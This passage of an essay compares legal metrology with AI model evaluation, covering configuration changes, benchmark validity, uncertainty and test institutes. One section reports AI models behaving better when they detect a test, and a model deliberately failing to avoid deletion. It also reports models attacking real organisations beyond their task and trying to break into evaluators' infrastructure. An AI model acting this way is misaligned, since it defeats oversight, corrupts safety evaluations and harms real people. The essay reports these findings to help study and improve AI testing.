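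The check works only for someone who can read the file. Most customers reach a model over the internet and see only its name, which can stay the same when the model changes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), for example, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google. They had to leave it out of the final comparison because Google had retired it and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

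A model can answer the same question differently the second time even if its weights haven't changed, because under providers' usual settings it picks each word partly at random. Repeated weighings of the same load vary too, but R 76 limits how much.

### What the hash leaves out

The weights are only part of the system customers use. Other parts can change while the hash of the weights stays the same. These include the serving software, which runs the model and limits its computing for each answer, the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Further training changes the hash, but as the German experiment with vehicle pictures showed, nobody can tell from the new hash whether the change was trivial or drastic.

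The computing limit alone can make a large difference. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models answered four versions of an easy question correctly, four times each, and repeated the test with less computing for the model's reasoning:

| Model | Highest setting | Reduced setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 67.6% | 35.3% |
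| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 44.7% | 8.0% |

The reduced setting was "low" for the first three models and no reasoning at all for the last. A provider could switch to a lower setting to save money, and the accuracy figure in its instructions for use would immediately be wrong. In the table, GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 32.3, so no single correction would work for all models.

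A tested system can also differ from the released one in its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that models normally go through cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that the company includes at release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Claude Mythos 5 without them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing this way is useful because attackers may find a way around a filter, and a regulator wants to know what the model could then do. But the result describes a configuration that ordinary customers don't get, so the released system needs its own test.

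Safeguards can also affect harmless work. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the attempts in the Google benchmark, though none involved a dangerous request. Counting the refusals as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

A developer could extend the hash to the system prompt, the filters and the serving software, since these are also files. The hash would then cover most of the system, but not the information its tools retrieve. A model with web search can find a working attack method that was published after the test.

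### Performance between the tested points

Testers can check a scale at only a few loads and interpolate between them because the metal in its load cell bends smoothly. OIML D 31 warns that such interpolation may fail for dynamic modules, whose parameters can change during use. It may also fail for a network whose weights never change, because the network has no physical part that makes its answers vary smoothly between tested inputs.

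*Humanity's First Exam* comes close to a direct test of interpolation. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three versions that change the names, order or pictures but keep the same logic and difficulty. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. At least three of four people had to solve each original question, which typically took them a minute. Every model answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt.

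The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%.

Much of this fall comes from requiring repeated success. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get sixteen in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

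How the failures were distributed within families matters more for interpolation. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly four times in a row. If success on one version were independent of success on the others, the model would do this for all four versions in about 77.4% of families (0.938⁴). It did so in 80.5%, only slightly more. A tester who had seen the model solve three versions would therefore have learned little about whether it would solve the fourth.

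Errors within a family were also usually confined to one of its four versions. Among the best 12 models, this was true of 61% to 85% of the families with any error. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together had 11 wrong answers out of 324. This resembles a scale that is accurate at 5 kg and 7.5 kg but 20 g off at a weight in between.

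These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors matter little for a system that handles only text. Individual human raters solved 91% of the original questions.

The legal consequences depend on which duty applies. If a provider declares 97% accuracy under Article 15, an employer still doesn't know whether the software will treat two nearly identical applications alike. A threshold for dangerous abilities has a different problem, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. The five best models got at least one of the sixteen answers right in every family, so a model's failure on one version of a hacking task is weak evidence that it can't do the next.

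### Does a useful test need a theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, concluding that no benchmark of any size can currently show that an AI system will be safe in use.

They distinguish two parts of regulation: procedural rules, which require reports and documentation, and scientific tests, which establish that a product works. They find that AI laws concentrate on procedure and leave the tests undefined, citing the AI Act's call for benchmarks as an example. They attribute this gap to nobody being able to explain why a deep learning model gives a particular answer, a problem legislators seem unaware of.

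They compare this with testing cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. In a drug trial, researchers know from pharmacology which patient traits matter, such as body weight, and therefore whom to include. In both fields, a causal theory connects the few cases tested with the many that follow. A neural network may instead rely on any pattern in its training data.

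Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a toy with a built-in chatbot. A regulator tests whether it refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing any request that contains "help", then give bomb instructions to a child who asks without saying "help". They would therefore require a human to oversee and take responsibility for every AI decision in high-risk uses, however well the system scored. Low-risk products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes.

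The complaint about undefined tests still largely holds, since none of the main laws sets a public figure for tested ability.

Tests don't always need a causal theory, at least in legal metrology. A laboratory that checks household meters by random sampling doesn't need to know why meters go wrong, because the sample gives the same protection against a bad batch whether the cause is sand, wear or poor assembly. A good theory doesn't guarantee a good test either. Physicists understood the sensors in electricity meters well, but the standard test did not include the current from a dimmer.

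Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that drugs have unexplained side effects and that regulators work with great uncertainty about climate and earthquakes, but they argue that these fields have some causal theory, which scientists can correct after a failure, whereas deep learning has none. The difference is real but less absolute than they suggest. Kelly and colleagues found, for instance, that more reasoning helped models much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Testers can use this regularity to decide where to look for errors even without an explanation for it, much as utilities test water meters from similar networks together.

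Their point about sampling is harder to answer. Random sampling works only if the sample comes from the population that the conclusion is about. A utility can draw its sample from a list of its 1,200 meters, but nobody has a list of the questions that people will ask a chatbot next year. Some users will also search for questions it handles badly.

They also point out that developers who keep modifying a model until it passes end up fitting it to the benchmark, even when the questions are hidden. Meter sampling would fail in the same way if a utility could keep drawing new samples until one passed. A batch with an 8% chance of passing each time would be more likely than not to pass within ten attempts. The meter scheme prevents this with sampling rules that require no theory of meters, and a regulator could also limit repeated attempts at an AI test. But such rules wouldn't supply the missing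 list of future questions. An AI test can support conclusions about a defined set of tasks much better than conclusions about everything a system might encounter.

### Systems that react to the test

A load cell measures a reference weight the same way it measures a bag of apples. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had written software to make them do so. A language model receives its test as text, like any other request, and can pick up signs that it is being evaluated even if nobody intended it to.

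*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real-use prompts by reading the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. The classifiers also correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests, so these evaluations may look artificial to the model.

More recent models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on results from its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs, one of these models, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its user, rather than what it can do. The figure comes from a Chinese news article, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Chow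 (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

Suspicion alone does not invalidate a test. A shop assistant who wonders whether each customer is an inspector, and weighs everyone's apples correctly, passes honestly. Likewise, a model that suspected it was being tested as often in real use as in tests might behave the same way in both. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays consistent whether or not a model believes it is being tested. The 96% figure does not measure this invariance.

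In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A small experiment on a related model did measure an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat and began some runs with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative and chose the prompt change that had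 looked most revealing in earlier tests. Still, a regulator who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the announcement.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes other experiments that point in the same direction. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they strengthened that awareness. An alignment test can therefore make a model look better than it is.

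Believing that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was supposed to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated repetitions that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the scene is simulated.

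Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This is hard to settle with a test that the models recognise.

### Deliberate underperformance

Capability tests are harder to distort in this way. A model can appear well behaved by behaving well during the test, but recognising a test doesn't enable it to solve a problem that is beyond it. The main worry is that it fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

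IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from a policy institute, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. This case shows that a model can fail a test deliberately, though not that models often do. Deliberate failure would matter a great deal under a law with a capability threshold, because a low score would avoid the stricter duties. If the threshold were 40 of 100 hacking tasks, a model that could solve 50 would fall below it by deliberately failing 11 of those. The developer would also benefit from the low score and could train the model to produce it, which would be much closer to what Volkswagen did.

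Testers can't rely on the model to disclose that it has recognised a test. IAPS cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). The European Commission can demand access to the weights, which would let testers look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Such signs would show that the model had recognised the test, but not what score it could have achieved.

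Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations of this assessment, including that these capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of evaluations may be more widespread, than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Scores can also be too high. AISI found models cheating in capability tests and treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some. One cybersecurity test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and the attempt set off a security alert. If the model had got in and obtained the answer, a scoring program might have recorded a pass.

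A scale behaves during a test as it normally does, unless somebody has tampered with it. Testers cannot assume this of a capable model, so they first have to establish that it did not behave differently because it was being tested. Even then, they have to treat a low score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### Why events matter more than time

The interval between two verifications of a scale depends on how fast its error grows. Model weights don't degrade this way. OIML defines durability as an instrument's ability to maintain its performance over a period of use, and by that definition an intact file of weights is perfectly durable. Its hash will be the same in ten years, even if people have used the model a billion times. However, the model's abilities can change by any amount on the day somebody retrains it or connects it to a new tool, so the unlimited interval that wear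 alone would allow is far too long.

Such changes are frequent. Of the 18 models in the main comparison of *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, 16 came out after the researchers had finished the questions in late July. An annual check could have missed several versions in a row. A model can also change a lot when its version number barely does. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the share of question families answered without any error rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. The two versions also reacted very differently to an announced test.

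It therefore makes more sense to tie retesting to events. Legal metrology already has the idea. A scale needs a new verification after repair, whatever the date on its sticker, and D 31 defines an event as a change to a parameter or adjustment factor, or an update of a software module. For an AI system, the list would have to extend beyond the model:

| Event | Hash of the weights | What to test again |
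|---|---|---|
| Further training | New | In principle everything, because any ability may have changed |
| New tool, such as one that runs code | Same | Tasks that the tool could help with |
| Different computing limit per answer | Same | Declared accuracy, and abilities close to a threshold |
| New system prompt | Same | Behaviour that the instructions could affect |
| Changed or removed filter | Same | Whether dangerous requests get through, and whether harmless ones still do |

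Not every event needs the full programme. When a manufacturer changes a scale's housing, the laboratory repeats only the tests that the housing could affect. It is harder to predict what a change to an AI system could affect. A scale can go straight back into use after a traced update because the update leaves the calibration settings alone. Further training, however, changes the parameters that all of a model's abilities depend on. A short set of tests after each training run could show whether a longer set is necessary, but it might miss an isolated failure of the kind the Google benchmark found.

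Changes outside an AI system can affect its performance even when the system itself is not updated. Software that ranks job applicants may become less accurate as new occupations appear and applicants write their CVs differently. Somebody may also publish a better way of prompting a model, so that it solves tasks it failed in the original test, with the same weights. Regulators could require a retest after such a publication, but they won't notice every one, so they would still need to set a maximum interval between tests. Its length would depend on how fast uses and techniques change, which an endurance test of the model cannot measure.

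Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can train it further, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and the original developer may never find out. By contrast, a repairer who opens a scale has to break a seal, so the next inspector can tell that it was opened.

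## What would serve AI tests as reference weight and error limit?

An inspector who finds a broken seal on a scale can still check the scale's accuracy by putting a reference weight on the pan. The check works because calibrations have established the weight's value independently of the scale. Under R 76, the weight's error may be at most a third of the scale's error limit. If the scale then shows 2.510 kg for a 2.500 kg weight, the scale is wrong.

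Some AI tests have a close equivalent to a reference weight. Suppose a provider declares that its software recognises the type of vehicle in 97% of photographs. Testers can run it on 1,000 photographs that people have already classified and use those classifications as the reference. Some of the classifications may be wrong. If a regulator allowed the declared figure to be off by 3 percentage points, the one-third rule would permit mistakes in at most 1% of the classifications, or 10 photographs.

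Testing a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, reverses the roles, so that the set of tasks is the instrument and the model is the load. Testers can see whether a model broke into a simulated network, so each result may be beyond dispute. But to calibrate the set of tasks, they would need a model whose ability they already knew from some other source, as inspectors know the mass of a reference weight. No such model exists, and researchers disagree about what a value for its ability would mean.

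### What kind of quantity is a capability?

One answer treats capability like mass, but leaderboard scores don't support the same arithmetic. Two 2.5 kg weights balance a 5 kg weight, so anyone can check that 5 kg is twice 2.5 kg. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts the properties of AI systems by how much arithmetic they support. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters have a true zero, so one model can use twice as much energy as another. Leaderboard scores only rank models. A model that solves 80% of its tasks does better than one that solves 40%, but that doesn't make it twice as capable.

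Even a ranking needs some consistency. If model A is more capable than B, and B more capable than C, then A must be more capable than C. Suppose testers compare the three models at finding software flaws, exploiting them and avoiding detection:

| Skill | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A | B | C |
| Exploiting flaws | B | C | A |
| Avoiding detection | C | A | B |

A beats B at two of the three skills, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two. Any overall ranking depends on how heavily the tester weights each skill. Perrier concludes that a single scale for capability might not exist.

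Perrier would use metrology for the hardware and psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, for behaviour. One psychometric method, item response theory, gives each task a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*, and estimates both from the models' successes and failures. In its simplest form, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit more able succeeds about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of these predictions, so differences between abilities are meaningful but ratios aren't, as with temperatures in degrees Celsius. The method can put models on one scale even if they attempted partly different tasks. However, the simplest form assumes that a single ability explains all the results, and that assumption fails for models like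 A, B and C.

Psychometrics leads to the second answer, that a capability is an abstract concept like intelligence or democracy, which people can measure only through its observable signs. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science with four levels. For cyberattacks, the levels might look like this:

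| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a model that "helps with cyberattacks" |
| Systematised concept | How much the model raises an amateur's chance of taking over a power company's network within a week |
| Measurement instruments | A simulated network, volunteers with and without the model, and scoring rules |
| Measurements | 30% of volunteers succeed with the model and 10% without it |

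Another tester could define the same background concept as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes alone. Both definitions are reasonable, but a model that explains well but acts clumsily would score high on the first and low on the second. Separating the levels lets legislators and power companies argue about the definition without reading test code.

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against. They propose seven kinds of evidence in place of a reference weight. For a hacking test, content validity means that the tasks cover the relevant parts of an attack, and convergent validity means that the scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. Predictive validity means that models with higher scores give more help in real attacks, but waiting for such attacks would be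 an unsafe way to check this. The evidence also needs review whenever the test's purpose changes. A benchmark that helps companies choose a security tool isn't necessarily suitable for deciding which models need stricter protection.

Many benchmarks lack such evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. The paper concludes that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. That is too harsh for a benchmark that only compares models on its own tasks, but a legal threshold needs a justified link between the tasks and the danger. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, found that AI risk measurements generally lacked standardisation, repeatability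 and precision.

The choice of measurand can change a result considerably even when the test data stay the same. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, but the second kind was almost three times as common in real use. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused requests about self-harm per million conversations and 69 involving hate or toxic language. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests. It is also of little use for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who sends dangerous requests on purpose.

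### Scores defined by a procedure

A third answer is to define the score as whatever a stated procedure produces, as with Rockwell hardness. This avoids the question of what a capability really is. Legal metrology regulates some quantities defined this way, such as the moisture content of grain. Buyers pay less for wet grain, so many countries regulate the moisture meters they use, and OIML has a Recommendation for them, R 59. To get the reference value, a laboratory weighs a sample of ground grain, dries it in an oven at a prescribed temperature for a prescribed time, and weighs it again. If 100 g of wheat loses 14 g, its moisture content is 14%. A hotter oven or a longer drying time could give a different figure, but that figure would not be more correct, because the law refers to the prescribed procedure.

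A law could define a "cyber score" in the same way, by fixing the tasks, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rules. Laboratories could then reproduce the score without agreeing on a theory of capability. But grain moisture is useful in trade because it tracks something buyers care about. Water adds weight without adding food, and wet grain spoils. A cyber score would also need evidence that it tracks the danger the law addresses, because a fixed procedure only makes the score repeatable.

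The procedure must be very detailed, because small changes to it can have large effects. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out by acting in them. It reports that people could solve all the environments and that leading models scored under 1% in March.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official set-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping the reasoning and summarising older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the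 official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it used a standardised approach, without settings specific to one provider, to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize has since used two set-ups, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of that model's run at $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it, so a higher score with the adapter wouldn't simply reflect more computing.

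| Model | Month in 2026 | Official or standard set-up | Set-up suited to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | Under 1% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | About triple, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter results for November come from ARC Prize's results table, and the standard ones from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 9 points under the standard set-up but trails by about 2 with the adapter, so even the ranking depends on the procedure. GPT-6.2 Astra would meet a capability threshold of 80% under one set-up but not the other.

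Either set-up can be right, because they answer different questions. A customer who wants to compare models under equal conditions might prefer the standard one. A regulator worried about attackers needs to know what a model can do when somebody gets the most out of it, and should use the set-up that gives the higher score.

The benchmark also ran out of range within eight months. By mid-November the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% with the adapter, so their scores hardly distinguished them, as a 15 kg scale can't compare loads of 20 kg and 30 kg. The benchmark could still separate them from smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8%. If a legislature had set a threshold of 50% in March, no model would have been near it then, but models from all three companies would have passed it before the end of the year.

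Models with similar benchmark scores can also perform differently on actual work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

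This is a failure of convergent validity if both measures are supposed to capture the same general ability. The index may not measure some weaknesses seen in the study, where models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The tasks came from a single employer, so tasks from another workplace might show a smaller gap or favor the other model. But an employer who chose between the two models by their index scores would have expected no difference.

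### Which side of the limit?

Suppose a law requires stronger security for any model that can solve at least 50% of a defined class of hacking tasks. Testers draw 200 tasks at random from that class, and a model solves 88 of them, or 44%. The 50% threshold applies to the whole class, so the regulator has to allow for sampling error.

If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the result is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the tester adds 1.645 standard errors, because 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side. The bound is 44 + 5.8 = 49.8%, just below the limit. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the model is exempt.

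But hacking tasks often come in related groups. Five tasks might all involve the same kind of server, so a model that can exploit that server's weakness would tend to solve all five. Suppose the 200 tasks form 40 such groups, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. If *v* is the variance of one result, the sum of five independent results has a variance of 5*v*. In a related group, each of the 20 ordered pairs of different tasks adds another 0.3*v*, for a total of 11*v*. The variance is 11/5 = 2.2 times as large, so the 200 tasks carry only as much information as about 91 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.5 × √2.2 ≈ 5.2 points and the upper bound to 52.6%, which reverses the verdict even though the model's answers are the same.

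When a result is this close to the limit, the verdict can depend on the formula. The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact binomial calculation for independent tasks gives an upper bound of about 50.1%, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 88 or fewer of 200 tasks 5.2% of the time. The rules therefore have to fix the formula and the treatment of related tasks before the test, so that a developer cannot choose the verdict by picking a formula after seeing the result. Many benchmarks are far from meeting this standard. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or only on pass rates of this kind, typically without confidence intervals.

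A decision rule must also settle who bears the remaining doubt. One way is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score at which the decision changes. Using the bell curve again, the 200 tasks give these results:

| Decision rule | Duty applies above, if tasks are independent | Duty applies above, if tasks are in groups of five | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty applies unless the test shows that ability is below 50% | 44.2% | 41.5% | The developer |
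| The regulator treats the score as exact | 50% | 50% | Both sides |
| The duty applies only if the test shows that ability is above 50% | 55.8% | 58.5% | The public |

Treating the score as exact follows OIML's principle of shared risk, which requires a cap on the uncertainty of the test. That cap is easy to meet with good reference weights. For an AI test, shrinking the guard band to 2 points would take about 1,700 independent tasks, or 3,700 tasks if they came in groups of five. Rerunning the same 200 tasks would reduce the effect of a model's random variation between attempts, but wouldn't enlarge the sample of tasks.

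The case for counting measurement uncertainty against the developer is strongest when the consequence is a precaution. A false alarm costs the developer money for security it didn't need, while a missed threshold could leave a dangerous model open to theft. This rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because a developer whose model is below the limit can show it by paying for more tasks. If uncertainty counted in the developer's favor, the developer would gain from a small, imprecise test. With only 50 independent tasks, its model could score 61% before the duty applied.

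The argument is weaker when the consequence is a fine or a ban. German courts normally subtract a tolerance from speed measurements before they punish a driver, and a developer facing a penalty could reasonably ask for similar treatment. One law could use both rules, requiring precautions above 44.2% and imposing a prohibition only above a much higher limit plus its own guard band.

None of this arithmetic covers systematic errors. The margin for 200 independent tasks is about 6 points, but changing the set-up moved GPT-6.2 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points. A confidence interval also doesn't account for tasks that leaked into the training data or a model that fails on purpose. A metrologist would include such effects in the uncertainty calculation alongside sampling error, but for AI tests, nobody can yet reliably quantify most of them. The *Singapore Consensus* expects better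 metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins, which implies that regulators need large ones for now.

The 50% limit also needs a reason. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), benchmarks help people set minimum performance levels but rarely define what performance is adequate for a particular policy. OIML faces the same problem in its guide on household meters, where it openly treats the 8% limit for bad meters as a political decision. Consumers can at least understand what it means for 8% of meters to be bad. To choose a limit for hacking tasks, legislators would need to know how much more likely damage becomes when a model solves 50% of them instead of 40%.

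### What public institutes are building

Public institutes expanded their work on AI measurement in 2026. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, now runs a Centre for AI Measurement. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*, a government procurement notice, values the contract at £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030. The centre officially launched on November 10. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists methods for defining what testers measure, quantifying uncertainty and producing reliable evidence about performance in practice.

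The centre is also meant to help companies try out new testing tools, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) lists highly capable systems as a focus of the centre's research. The launch programme included talks on turning general frameworks into measurement protocols. A score defined by its procedure requires detailed protocols of this kind. But £2.6 million a year has to cover research, industry support and coordination, so the centre is unlikely to produce such protocols for every dangerous ability.

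In the United States, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Organisations submit a data set and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models itself on data it does not release, so that nobody can train a model on the questions. Every model is tested on the same data with the same metrics, and NIST (2026) promises in its road map to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. It plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tests over four phases.

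This programme resembles a type-test laboratory more than most AI testing does, because a neutral body keeps the reference answers secret and applies the same procedure to everyone. The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answers for mistakes, whereas anyone with the right equipment can recalibrate a weight. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the tests as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them measures a dangerous ability, and no legal duty depends on the scores.

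The closest thing to an international text on test methods is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of public institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. They should write a precise definition of what they are measuring before they start, justify their choice of tasks, and report uncertainty. They should use the same scoring rules for all models, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, the question on which OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed.

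The guidance also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and keep the other 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators often make these adjustments to get the best performance from a model. If they do so on the tasks used for the final score, they fit the set-up to those tasks and the score comes out too high, which would bias a threshold decision.

With 200 tasks, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. If a model solves 44% of 50 independent tasks, the upper bound is about 55.5%, compared with 49.8% for 200 tasks, so the test can no longer show that the model is below 50%. To keep 200 tasks for the final score, evaluators would need roughly 670 to 1,000 in all. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large collection of tasks needs a smaller share for adjustment.

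Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers that a simple program can't check. Under the guidance, evaluators should compare a representative sample of these grades with human judgements. In Epoch's study, models preferred their own output to better human work. A grader with that preference would act like an inaccurate reference weight and raise the scores of models that write as it does.

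The text is closer to an OIML Document than to an OIML Recommendation. It advises evaluators but sets no error limit, minimum number of tasks or pass mark, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, as a model would when breaking into a computer network. UK AISI acknowledges that there is no settled best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models. According to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

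## Which mechanisms could AI testing adopt?

Evaluators face no penalty for ignoring the network's guidance, but a scale manufacturer has to follow R 76 in a country that has adopted it, because certificates, inspections and fines are all based on its text. Legislators could borrow nine such mechanisms for AI testing, but each relies on conditions that AI systems may not meet.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does it transfer? |
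|---|---|---|
| Written model procedure | Agreement on the measurand, and a test that stays useful for years | Altered: a lasting procedure with replaceable tasks |
| Type certificate | A specimen that represents the product, and smooth behaviour between tested points | Altered: one configuration and a defined set of tasks |
| Software identification | Files that somebody can check | Whole for files, altered for models that customers reach over the internet |
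| Logged updates | Changes that leave the tested properties alone | The log whole, the exemption from retesting only for narrow changes |
| Authorised test bodies | Competence, independence and a supervisor | Whole as a legal form, with stricter rules on money |
| Mutual recognition | A common procedure, and trust in foreign laboratories | Altered, and only after the procedure exists |
| Market surveillance | Products as customers get them | Whole, with disguised tests |
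| Withdrawal from use | Control over every copy | Altered for hosted models, not at all for published weights |
| Right of challenge | Records, and a look at the method | Altered: confidential review of secret tasks |

### Procedures, certificates and hashes

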